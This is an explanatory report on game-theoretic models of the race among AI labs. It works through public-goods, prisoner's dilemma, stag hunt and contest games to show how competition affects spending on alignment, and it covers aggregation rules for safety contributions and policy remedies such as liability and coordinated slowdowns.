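# AI race games in which labs compete on capability and share the cost of alignment

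## Background: the race, the shared risk and the incentive to free ride

An AI race game is a model or exercise in which players represent companies, or sometimes countries, that compete to develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Each player gains from being ahead, but all of them stand to lose if anyone's system causes a disaster, so the money or time that one player spends on preventing a disaster protects them all. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers use these games to study why companies that fear the same accident might still do too little to avoid it.

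In one possible round, four companies, which researchers usually call labs, each receive 100 units of computing power. Each lab privately divides its units between capability (how much its AI systems can do) and alignment (work on making those systems do what their developers intend and not cause a disaster). A referee then announces the new capability scores but keeps the alignment figures secret. Luck in research also affects the scores, so nobody can use a rival's score to work out how many units it put into alignment. All the alignment units go into a shared pool, and the larger the pool, the lower the chance that a disaster ends the game for everyone.

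Real labs also have to divide a limited budget. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a lab that splits its chips, data centres and electricity among serving customers, capability research and safety research. The temptation to skimp on safety is also real. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on developers to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several competing firms voiced support. According to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), one obstacle to any such plan is the fear at each firm that its competitors would keep going at full speed while it held back.

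This report uses several terms from game theory. A player is anyone who makes a choice in the game. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, and it can represent profit, market share or survival. A choice is dominant if it gives the player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. A game can therefore have several equilibria, and the players may not reach the one they like best.

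A public good, such as street lighting, benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. In the round above, the public good is the lower chance of disaster. A lab free rides when it puts all its units into capability and relies on the other three to lower that chance by putting units into alignment.

### The four-lab public-goods game

Experimental economists have a standard game for this situation, and it is simple enough to work through by hand. Four labs have 1 unit each. A lab can keep its unit or contribute it to a common pool, and a contribution here means alignment investment. The game multiplies everything in the pool by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the four labs, contributors or not. Each contributed unit therefore costs the contributor 1 and pays 0.4 to every lab. If a lab contributes an amount c, its payoff is

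payoff = 1 − c + 0.4 × (total contributed by all four labs).

If all four labs contribute everything, each gets 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If none contributes, each keeps its 1 unit. If three contribute and one does not, the free rider keeps its unit and gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, for a total of 2.2, while the three contributors get 1.2 each. A lab that contributes alone gets 0.4.

| Number of other labs that contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
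|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from contributing | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Payoff from keeping the unit | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

In every column, keeping the unit yields 0.6 more than contributing it. Contributing nothing is therefore the dominant strategy, and the only Nash equilibrium is for all four labs to keep their units and get 1 each, although they would get 1.6 each if they all contributed. Seeing the other labs' contributions before choosing would not help in a single round, because a lab that knew the other three had contributed would still gain 0.6 by keeping its own unit.

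Each unit a lab contributes to the pool is worth 1.6 units to the four labs together, so the group gains. The contributing lab gets back only 0.4 units, so it loses by contributing. If the multiplier were above 4 instead of 1.6, each lab would contribute out of self-interest, and if it were below 1, contributions would leave the group worse off.

The game does not model a race, because a unit that a lab keeps is worth 1 to it no matter how much its rivals keep. In a race, the lab spends that unit on capability and takes part of its gain from its rivals' share, which makes keeping the unit even more tempting. The game also assumes that labs can simply add their alignment spending together, but a good deal of alignment work does not combine that simply.

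### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken

When two labs each choose whether to hold back or rush, each lab has four possible payoffs, and the ranking of these payoffs determines what kind of game it is. A lab's payoff is usually called R (reward) if both hold back, T (temptation) if it rushes alone, S (sucker's payoff) if it holds back alone, and P (punishment) if both rush.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, includes a scenario of this kind. An executive at a fictional company must decide whether to delay a system that will manage power grids until the alignment work is finished, or release it with known gaps. A competitor faces the same decision. If both delay, they probably split the market (R). If one rushes alone, it takes nearly all the business (T) and the other gets its worst outcome (S). Provided both firms prefer delaying together to rushing together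 (P), the order is T > R > P > S, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Rushing is the dominant strategy, so both firms rush and end up worse off than if both had delayed.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation around 1950. Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both stayed silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument for defecting requires only that each player knows its own payoffs, so neither lab has to guess what the other is thinking.

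The stag hunt gets its name from hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Its payoff order is R > T > P > S (T and P may also be equal). A lab prefers to hold back if its rival does, and to rush if its rival rushes. There are therefore two equilibria, and both labs prefer the one in which they hold back. Chicken is named after the dare in which two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses face. Its payoff order is T > R > S > P. Each lab would like to be the only one that rushes, but both rushing is the worst outcome, so each holds back if it is sure the other will rush. In each of the two equilibria, one lab rushes and the other holds back.

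*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries racing towards an AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. The algebra works equally well for two labs. Whoever arrives first gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of arriving first. If only one rushes, the slower one's chance drops to x, which is below one half. If either rushes, both lose c because of the danger. Rushing against a rival that holds back therefore raises the expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but also brings the loss c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the extra prize is larger than c, and a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, when c is larger.

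Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25 as an illustration. The extra prize is then 0.25 × 8 = 2.

| Cost of the danger | Both hold back (R) | Rush alone (T) | Hold back alone (S) | Both rush (P) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if anyone rushes | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 if anyone rushes | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | Stag hunt |
| 1 if one rushes, 4 if both do | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 | Chicken |

In the bottom row, a second reckless developer adds to the danger, whereas in the original model one does as much damage as two. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this change would alter the game, and in this example it becomes a game of chicken.

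The label matters because a remedy for one of these games can fail in another, or do harm. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a simple test. Let p be the probability that a lab assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back is then the better choice if

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

In the prisoner's dilemma in the table, no probability satisfies this condition, so even sincere assurances from the rival don't help. The payoffs have to change, through a fine, liability for damage, customers who refuse to pay for unsafe products, or the prospect of retaliation in later rounds. In the stag hunt, the condition holds once p is above two thirds. The labs then need evidence about each other, and inspections that show a rival is holding back may be enough. In chicken, the condition holds only while p is below one half. A lab that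 becomes more confident in its rival's restraint has more reason to rush, so the inspections that help in a stag hunt could make matters worse. Askell and colleagues note this reversal for games of the chicken type. These labs need a way to settle who gives way, or a penalty for rushing.

A penalty is the more robust tool because a fine above 2 on each lab that rushes makes holding back the dominant strategy in all three rows of the table. But nobody can fine a lab without knowing that it rushed, and if rushing means skimping on alignment, outsiders can't see the evidence.

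Writers on AI disagree about which game best describes the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then rejects it because racing raises risks and provokes rivals to race as well. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is so dangerous that it is better modelled as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, quantifies this claim. If neither side builds, the payoff is zero. A side that builds alone gains W if its AI is aligned and loses D if it is not. Building alone stops being attractive once the probability of disaster exceeds W / (W + D), which is 50 percent if D equals W and 10 percent if D is nine times W. The formula leaves out the harm of losing the race, because a side that builds while its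 rival waits cannot lose to that rival.

One reader of the essay objected that the people in charge may see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, which would make W very large for them and push the crossover back up. On the other hand, Askell and colleagues note that in many markets late entrants do better than pioneers. If that held for AI, there would be little reason to race. The two sides may also be playing different games. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, where the players are states, under some conditions the leader prefers to pause while the laggard prefers to race because it sees a small chance to overtake. Calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma is a claim about the size of the danger relative to the prize, and it should be supported with figures.

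### Patent races and collective action

These games build on two bodies of economic theory. One concerns patent races, in which firms spend on research and the first to succeed takes the largest reward. Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) studied how market structure affects the speed of research, and treated each firm's spending as a single decision. Fudenberg and co-authors (1983) and Harris and Vickers (1985, 1987) then let firms watch their rivals' progress and respond to it. Research does not create a danger shared by all the firms in any of these models, and Fudenberg and Koh identify that as the difference from their own.

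Because the labs share the danger, the theory of collective action applies. Paul Samuelson showed in 1954 that a public good is worth providing as long as its total benefit to everyone exceeds its cost. In the four-lab game, each unit contributed returns 1.6 units to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor, so a lab that contributes loses by it even though the group gains. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that self-interested members of a large group will not provide such a good unless something compels or rewards them, and that small groups have better prospects. The game partly supports his argument. With the multiplier fixed at 1.6, a contributor gets back 0.8 of its unit in a group of two and only 0.16 in a group of ten, but even in the group of two, each lab does better by free riding. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman combined a race with a shared disaster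 in an influential early model of AI development. Askell and colleagues later applied the language of collective action to AI companies, stressing that firms can cooperate on safety while still competing on research.

### Equations, experiments, simulations and table games

Much of the research consists of equations solved on paper. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Gan also fixes safety effort and lets each lab choose only how much of its computing power goes to capability research. In both models, labs contribute by limiting their speed, and no lab decides how much to spend on alignment. Solving a model shows what follows from its assumptions, but it cannot show that the managers of a real company would reason the same way.

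Controlled experiments put people in the labs' position and record what they choose. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. In each round, a company earns 2.4 for being unsafe alone, 2 if both are unsafe, 1 if both are safe and 0.6 for being safe alone. That order, T > P > R > S, belongs to a game called Deadlock, in which both players prefer rushing together to holding back together. The race as a whole is a dilemma because every unsafe choice adds to a risk of ruin. If that risk can reach more than about 13 percent, two companies that always play safe can expect to earn more than two that never do. Because only the company that took the risk can be ruined by it, safety in this game is a private precaution, and the results are much more relevant to the temptation to race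 than to free riding.

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can also act as the players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives them the same two-company game and extends it to larger groups. These simulations are easy to repeat with different numbers of players or levels of risk, but a board of directors may choose differently from a language model.

Board games and role-play are far more open-ended, with participants acting as companies or governments, negotiating, and improvising moves that the designers did not specify. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes sessions in which races broke out between companies, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. Governments in these sessions tended to focus on competition with China, while the labs focused on rapid development.

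## Which alignment work is a public good, and how contributions combine

Most race games represent each lab's alignment work as a single number. Real alignment work can produce research that any lab can use, a more reliable product for the lab's own customers, or a lower chance of a disaster that would hit everyone. Whether a lab's spending on alignment provides a public good or a private benefit depends on which of these it produces.

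### Research, reliable products and a lower risk of disaster

Economists call a good public if it is non-rival (one person's use leaves no less for others) and non-excludable (nobody can keep others from using it). *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) gives an international example of each combination of these properties. An oil reserve that crosses a border is rival and excludable, so it is a private good. A satellite network is non-rival but excludable, which makes it a club good. Ocean fish are open to everyone but run out, so they are a common good. A stable climate is non-rival and non-excludable, so it is a public good.

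Alignment research is non-rival, because ten labs can use the same training method as easily as one. It is excludable as long as the lab that produced it keeps it secret or patented, and becomes a public good only when the lab publishes it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this worsens free riding, because the knowledge is free to use but still expensive to produce. The computing power and skilled people the research requires are rival and excludable.

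A lab can also lose its lead by publishing alignment work. Better tools for understanding what happens inside a model help people oversee it, but they may also help developers build more powerful models. Blomquist and colleagues call this the safety-capability paradox. They think that monitoring tools, testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms can be separated from capability work, whereas technical alignment research and improvements in reliability are closely tied to it. A lab that pays to develop a new training method and then publishes it may therefore help its rivals catch up. Games in which each unit of resources goes to either alignment or capability leave out this effect.

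The reliability of a lab's own product, by contrast, is a private benefit from the lab's point of view, because the lab can charge customers for it and rivals get nothing from it. But some of the benefit goes to people who don't pay. Askell and colleagues use the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a possible brake fault. Buyers have a reason to pay for their own safety, but the fault could also have injured pedestrians and other drivers, who weren't party to the sale.

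A lower chance of a worldwide disaster passes both tests, but no lab can produce it directly. Suppose a lab finds a training method that makes its models less likely to deceive people. If it uses the method in secret, it improves its product and lowers the chance that its own system causes a disaster. If it publishes the method, it may also lower the risk from other labs' systems, provided those labs adopt it. How much protection everyone gets depends on how the labs' efforts combine.

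### Five ways to combine contributions

The standard public-goods game adds contributions together. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared this rule with two others, and Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* explains all three with a walled city. If the city's defense depends on the strength of a single wall, the builders' total effort matters. If the wall varies in height and attackers can climb over the lowest stretch, only that stretch matters. If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters.

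In the following definitions, a contribution is the amount of alignment investment a lab makes.

- **Sum:** the level of safety is the total of all contributions.
- **Threshold:** everyone is protected if the total reaches a fixed amount, and nobody is if it falls short.
- **Weakest link:** the level of safety is the smallest contribution. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes this as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is what individual i contributes and X is what everybody gets.
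- **Best shot:** the level of safety is the largest contribution.
- **Winner's contribution:** the level of safety is whatever the lab with the most capability contributed.

The last rule comes from the AI race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model as one in which each competitor chooses how likely its system is to avoid disaster, more safety slows development, and the winner's choice sets the risk for everyone.

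Suppose four labs have 10 units each. Lab A contributes 8 to alignment, B contributes 6, C contributes 2 and D contributes nothing. They put the rest into capability, so their capability scores are 2, 4, 8 and 10.

| Rule | Level of safety | Who could raise it with one more unit? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 16 | Any lab |
| Threshold of 20 | Missed by 4 | Nobody |
| Weakest link | 0 | Only D |
| Best shot | 8 | Only A |
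| Winner's contribution | 0 | Only D |

The labs spend the same 16 units in every row. All 16 are wasted under the weakest-link rule because D contributes nothing, and the 8 from B and C are wasted under the best-shot rule. The labs would reach the threshold if B, C or D added 4 units, but A can't close the gap alone because it has only 2 left.

The weakest-link rule and the winner's rule give the same level of safety here because the budgets are equal and chance doesn't affect the outcome, so the lab that contributes least always has the most capability. The two rules can differ when budgets are unequal. If A had 20 units and still contributed 8, it would lead with a capability of 12, and the level of safety would be 8 under the winner's rule but still 0 under the weakest-link rule. A careful lab with a large enough lead can protect everyone if only the winner's system is dangerous, but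 not if any lab's system could cause the disaster.

### How the rule changes the incentive to free ride

With two labs, each rule leads to one of the classic games from the previous section. Suppose a contribution costs a lab 2, and full safety is worth 3 to each lab. Under the sum rule, each contribution provides half of full safety. Under the weakest-link rule, there is no safety unless both labs contribute. Under the best-shot rule, one contribution provides full safety.

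| Rule | Both contribute (R) | Free ride on the other (T) | Contribute alone (S) | Neither contributes (P) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Weakest link | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | Stag hunt |
| Best shot | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline chicken |

Under the sum rule, both labs free ride, as in the public-goods game of the previous section. Under the weakest-link rule there is nothing to free ride on, because a lab that holds back destroys the benefit it hoped to enjoy. Its worry is that the other lab will hold back. Under the best-shot rule, one lab should do the work and the other should not, and they may both wait for the other to start. (The game is only borderline chicken because R and S are equal: a second contribution adds nothing.)

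The winner's rule needs different payoffs, since contributing also affects who wins. Suppose the winner gets 4 if there is no disaster, and all other payoffs are zero. A lab that contributes builds a system that is certain to be safe. A lab that skimps builds one that is safe with probability q, and always beats a lab that contributes. Labs that make the same choice have equal chances of winning. Two labs that contribute then expect 2 each, a lab that skimps alone expects 4q while its rival gets nothing, and two that skimp expect 2q each. If q is above one half, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If q is below one half, the risk of disaster outweighs the gain from skimping against a lab that contributes, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

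Varian lets players choose any level of effort and differ in how much they care. Let v be what a lab gains if the system works, c the cost of a unit of effort, and P(F) the probability that the system works when the combined effort is F. Under the sum rule, a lab keeps adding effort until

v × P′(F) = c,

which is the point where one more unit raises the probability by just enough to pay for itself. The lab with the highest ratio of v to c wants the largest total. Once it has supplied that total, no other lab has a reason to add anything, so one lab does all the work and the rest free ride.

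Under the weakest-link rule, no lab gains by exceeding the lowest effort among the others. Each lab will match that effort, up to the level at which it would stop even if the others did more. Any common level from zero to the lowest of these stopping levels is therefore a Nash equilibrium. All the labs prefer the highest such equilibrium, but they can get stuck at a lower one, including zero.

Under the best-shot rule, when two labs care about alignment almost equally, the one that cares slightly less can end up doing all the work, because the other would have to redo the whole job to improve on it. Varian treats the rule as equivalent to the sum, with the player who cares most doing everything, which is not quite right in this case.

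The effect of adding labs depends on how their contributions combine. If all labs are identical, adding more under the sum rule leaves total effort unchanged, although the ideal total rises because there are more labs to protect. Under the weakest-link rule, the best equilibrium equals the ideal however many labs there are. But when labs differ in their costs, each new lab in a weakest-link game may be the one that finds safety most expensive, and so reduce everyone's safety. The weakest-link rule can therefore leave everyone exposed to a single careless lab, even though it discourages free riding. Varian concludes that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow, while systems that depend on total effort become more reliable.

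Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would free ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. But the players moved in sequence, which makes the weakest-link game easier. Varian shows that if the second player can see what the first did, only the best weakest-link equilibrium survives, because the first player knows that the second will match it. Labs that can't see one another's alignment work don't have this advantage. Under the sum rule, moving in sequence never increases total effort and sometimes lowers it, because the first player can contribute nothing and leave the work to the second.

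Liability law would also have to reflect how the labs' efforts combine. Under the sum rule, Varian finds that it is enough to make the party that can prevent failure at the lowest cost pay for the others' losses. Under the weakest-link rule, a lab that expects full compensation from another has no reason to make an effort, and its neglect then causes the system to fail. Varian instead recommends a negligence standard, under which a court sets a level of care and only those who fall below it pay. To apply that standard to AI labs, a court would need to find out how much care each lab had taken.

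### The Tragedy of the AI Commons

In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) use a threshold game to study when voluntary AI ethics guidelines are likely to work. They cite a survey that found at least 84 documents with ethical principles for AI research, and other work suggesting that such documents have little effect on what people do.

The players in their model are AI researchers, who work in groups such as a laboratory or a university department. Each can follow a proposed norm or ignore it. A contribution is the cost of following it, such as extra precautions or a lucrative contract turned down. A group succeeds if the fraction of its members who follow the norm reaches a threshold. If it fails, then with probability r everyone in the group loses a fraction m of what they have. Following the norm costs a fraction c. A researcher who starts with b and follows the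 norm therefore expects

b − cb if the group succeeds, and

b(1 − rm) − cb if it fails.

Someone who ignores the norm gets the same amounts without paying cb.

In a group of four that needs three followers, with b = 10, c = 0.1, r = 0.5 and m = 0.8, following the norm costs 1 and failure costs each member 4 on average. A researcher who expects fewer than two of the others to follow gets 5 by following and 6 by not following. If exactly two others follow, the researcher gets 9 by following and 6 by not following. If all three others follow, following still yields 9, but not following yields 10. In equilibrium, either nobody follows the norm or exactly three people do and the fourth free rides. Getting three people to follow is therefore something like a stag hunt, and settling who gets to free ride is something like chicken.

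LaCroix and Mohseni simulate a population of 100 researchers who copy one another instead of working out their best choice. At each step, one researcher compares payoffs with another chosen at random and is more likely to copy the other's behaviour if it pays better. Some changes in behaviour are also random. Under some settings, the population settles close to everyone ignoring the norm. Under others, it also has a second stable state in which followers and free riders coexist, though it may still spend most of its time ignoring the norm. Universal compliance is rarely the only stable outcome.

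Cooperation does better when it requires little sacrifice, when people think failure is likely and would bring large losses, and when groups are small. The effect of risk depends only on the probability of failure multiplied by the size of the loss, so a 1 percent chance of losing everything has the same effect as a certain loss of 1 percent. Small groups help because each member is more likely to determine whether the group succeeds. LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommend modest agreements among small, decentralised groups that people join voluntarily.

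That recommendation is difficult to apply to a danger shared by all labs. In the model, a group that fails harms only its own members. A worldwide disaster would harm every lab, so the labs remain one group even if they divide into smaller agreements. LaCroix and Mohseni face a related difficulty in applying their advice to a UNESCO recommendation for 193 member states, and they suggest giving each state freedom over the details. Their game also has no prize for being ahead, and it assumes that people who say they will cooperate do so. They offer the results as tentative hypotheses. The findings about cost and perceived risk apply to AI labs more easily than the one about group size.

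### Which rule fits which alignment task

Discovering a training method that all labs can use is close to a best-shot problem, because one good method is enough. Labs may therefore wait for someone else to find it. Blomquist and colleagues classify breakthroughs in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, as best-shot. Once a lab publishes a method, the others still have to adopt it, which may take computing power or reduce performance. If any lab's system could cause a disaster, adoption is a weakest-link problem. In the example with four labs, Lab A's 8 units may have produced an excellent method, but the method doesn't protect anyone from Lab D's system until Lab D uses it.

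How labs' efforts to prevent model theft combine depends on how close the race is. If several labs hold equally dangerous models, a thief can target the lab with the poorest security, so the risk depends on the weakest link. If one lab is far ahead and only its model is worth stealing, only that lab's security matters, as under the winner's rule.

Contributions to the search for flaws combine more like a sum, because another team may find flaws the others missed, although the gains shrink as teams start to find the same ones. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that labs should test models together, partly because each lab has its own blind spots. He also proposes that labs agree to pause development when they cross certain safety limits. Such a pause resembles a threshold problem, since it achieves little unless enough of the leading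 labs take part. Felstead warns that the risk of prosecution under American antitrust law may deter labs from working together, even when the public would benefit.

Blomquist and colleagues consider monitoring AI development around the world a weakest-link task, like disease surveillance, where an outbreak in one unmonitored country can spread to all the others. Industries with similar problems have sometimes policed themselves. Askell and colleagues describe the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which nuclear power companies inspect plants and share good practice. Observers generally consider the institute more successful than Responsible Care, a comparable programme in the chemical industry. This may be because the institute has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government body that can impose penalties.

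### Is AI safety a public good or a private one?

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a survey of papers on AI safety and AI ethics, finds broad agreement in the papers on race incentives that competition undermines precautions. Researchers disagree mainly about whether developers and states can cooperate in a way that is credible and enforceable. They also disagree about the related question of how much of the value of safety a lab can keep for itself.

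AI safety is arguably a global public good, because a company bears the full cost of its precautions but can't charge everyone who benefits. Markets will then provide too little of it, as they do with climate protection. Blomquist and colleagues see this as justifying public investment and international coordination. They also point to an exception identified by Mancur Olson, the "privileged" group, in which at least one member gains enough from a public good to provide it whatever the others do. A powerful state might do this for AI safety, for instance by enforcing standards that mainly serve its own interests.

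Still, they are wary of calling safety a public good. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that build the most dangerous systems may escape blame. Companies may also do less safety research if they expect to have to share it.

The opposing argument is that safety is partly a private good, because customers will pay for it. In the standard economic reasoning that Askell and colleagues set out, buyers prefer safe products, accidents damage a company's reputation, and courts and regulators impose costs on careless firms. They think this is the most plausible explanation for why drug companies don't cut safety to the minimum, even though they also gain from getting to market early. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, also say alignment work is important for both commercial and safety reasons.

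This argument is convincing for product reliability, at least where customers can tell a reliable product from an unreliable one, but it is much weaker for disasters. Askell and colleagues note that customers can't easily assess a complex AI system, and that even its developer may misjudge the danger. Many victims could be people who never bought the product. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so it has little extra financial reason to avoid a disaster ten times worse than one that would already bankrupt it. And if AI advanced suddenly, the first lab to make the leap might gain an enormous advantage before customers or courts could react.

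Guest and colleagues recommend that governments and others acting in the public interest specifically support alignment work that reduces the risk of accidents or misuse. This makes sense if customers already pay for much of the rest, because a subsidy for anything labelled alignment could then pay labs for product improvements they would have made anyway.

Askell and colleagues identify five changes that make a company more willing to cooperate, that is, to maintain an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. The company can become more confident that others will cooperate, gain more when everyone cooperates (a higher R), lose less when it cooperates alone (a higher S), gain less by exploiting others (a lower T), or lose more when nobody cooperates (a lower P). Customers who pay for safety raise R and S, while liability for accidents lowers T and P.

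How much customers would have to pay depends on the aggregation rule. In the two-lab table, suppose customers pay an extra 0.6 to any lab that contributes. Under the sum rule, R rises to 1.6 and S to 0.1. Both are higher than what the lab would get by holding back, so contributing becomes the dominant strategy. Under the weakest-link rule, a lab that contributes alone still loses 1.4, so it still needs to trust its rival to contribute too. Under the best-shot rule, a lab whose rival contributes gets 1.6 by contributing as well and 3 by holding back. Under either of these last two rules, the payment would have to exceed 2, the full cost of the contribution, for a lab to contribute regardless of what it expected its rival to do.

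## How a prize for leading reduces contributions to safety

A lab that contributes to an ordinary public good gets back only part of what it puts in. In a race, it also falls behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a company that delays a model for extra testing and risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

A small change to the four-lab public-goods game adds this second loss. As before, each lab has 1 unit, and each contributed unit gives every lab 0.4. Now suppose a lab that keeps its unit spends it on capability and takes 0.1 worth of business from each of the other three. Keeping the unit now yields 0.9 more than contributing it, up from 0.6, because a contributor also gives up the 0.3 it could have taken from its rivals. If all four labs keep their units, the gains and losses from racing cancel out, so each still gets 1. If all four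 contribute, each still gets 1.6.

### A contest game

In a real race, what a lab takes from its rivals depends on how much more it spends on capability than they do. The following contest game, which is an illustration and not a published model, includes this effect. It divides the prize using a standard rule that economists call a Tullock contest.

N labs each have a budget of 1. Lab i puts xᵢ into capability and the rest, 1 − xᵢ, into alignment. The chance of avoiding disaster is the average alignment share across all the labs, so contributions add up as under the sum rule. If there is no disaster, the labs divide a prize of fixed size, and lab i's part of it is

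xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + x_Nʳ).

If there is a disaster, no lab gets anything, so a lab's expected payoff is the chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by its share of the prize.

The exponent r measures decisiveness, which is how strongly a lead in capability raises a lab's share of the prize. Suppose one of two labs has a capability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. If r is 0, they split the prize equally. The leader gets 60 percent if r is 1, 69 percent if r is 2, and 88 percent if r is 5. The exponent is low for a market in which customers use several suppliers and high for one in which nearly everyone buys the best model.

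To find the equilibrium, suppose all the labs have chosen the same x, and one of them considers moving a small amount e from alignment to capability. The average alignment share falls by e/N, which reduces the chance of avoiding disaster by a proportion e/(N(1 − x)). The lab's part of the prize grows by a proportion re(N − 1)/(Nx). The lab has no reason to move in either direction when the two proportions are equal:

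r(N − 1)/(Nx) = 1/(N(1 − x)).

Solving for the alignment share gives

1 − x = 1/(1 + r(N − 1)).

| Number of labs | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 40% | 25% | 14% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 5% |

Each figure is both the share of its budget that a lab puts into alignment and the chance of avoiding disaster. With four labs and r = 1, every lab puts three quarters of its budget into capability. The labs end up equally capable, so each gets a quarter of the prize if they avoid disaster. The chance of that is 25 percent, so each lab expects 0.0625 of the prize.

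If all four labs put 75 percent into alignment instead, they would still have equal shares of the prize, and each would expect 0.1875 of it. But if one lab then switched to 75 percent capability, its share would double to one half, while the chance of avoiding disaster would fall only from 75 to 62.5 percent. That lab would expect 0.31 of the prize, and the other three would expect 0.10 each.

Acting together, the labs would do best to put nearly everything into alignment, but only because the prize is fixed. They share the whole prize however little capability they build, so building capability gains the group nothing. In reality, AI that can do very little is worth little. If the prize instead equals the labs' average capability, the joint optimum is to put 50 percent into alignment. The equilibrium share becomes 1/(2 + r(N − 1)), which is 20 percent for four labs with r = 1.

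In that version with r = 1, each lab's income depends only on its own capability, so free riding accounts for the whole gap between 50 and 20 percent. Raising r to 2 restores the contest and lowers the share to 12.5 percent. The contest game is therefore useful for showing the direction of each effect, but not for estimating how much real labs should spend on alignment.

### Three labs, 18 months or 69

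Gan puts a similar contest into a model of AI development over time. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for capability research throughout the period. Another 5 percent always goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

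Slowing down counts as a contribution because safety knowledge grows over time, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability with more of it. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36 percent of what it would have been. The hazard includes both the danger of using a powerful model and the danger of training a stronger one. Slowing down therefore also adds some risk, because the labs spend more months exposed to the models they already have.

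A disaster at any lab wipes out what all the labs hope to gain. If no disaster happens, each lab keeps a business of some value, and one of them also wins a commercial prize. A lab's odds of winning the prize depend on how many months ahead of its rivals it arrives. A one-year lead multiplies its odds against a given rival by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two rivals that are tied with each other wins 55 percent of the time.

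Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the hazard before a lab will accept it. Let d be the monthly rate at which labs discount later profits, κ the decisiveness of the contest (how much a month's lead improves the odds), and π the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. A lab accepts the delay if the reduction in hazard is at least

Nd + κ(N − 1)π.

A rule that slows all the labs together is worth accepting even if it reduces the danger by only d, because no lab falls behind and the industry as a whole gets the full benefit of the lower danger.

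With three labs, d is 0.25 percent, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. The common rule's hurdle is then 0.25 percent a month and a racing lab's is about 8.3 percent, 33 times as high. Each racing lab counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality. It therefore wants three times the reduction, which adds 0.5 percentage points to its hurdle. The contest adds the other 7.5 points, because a lab that waits gives its rivals better odds.

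| Three labs | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, each lab counting all the danger it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Choosing separately, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

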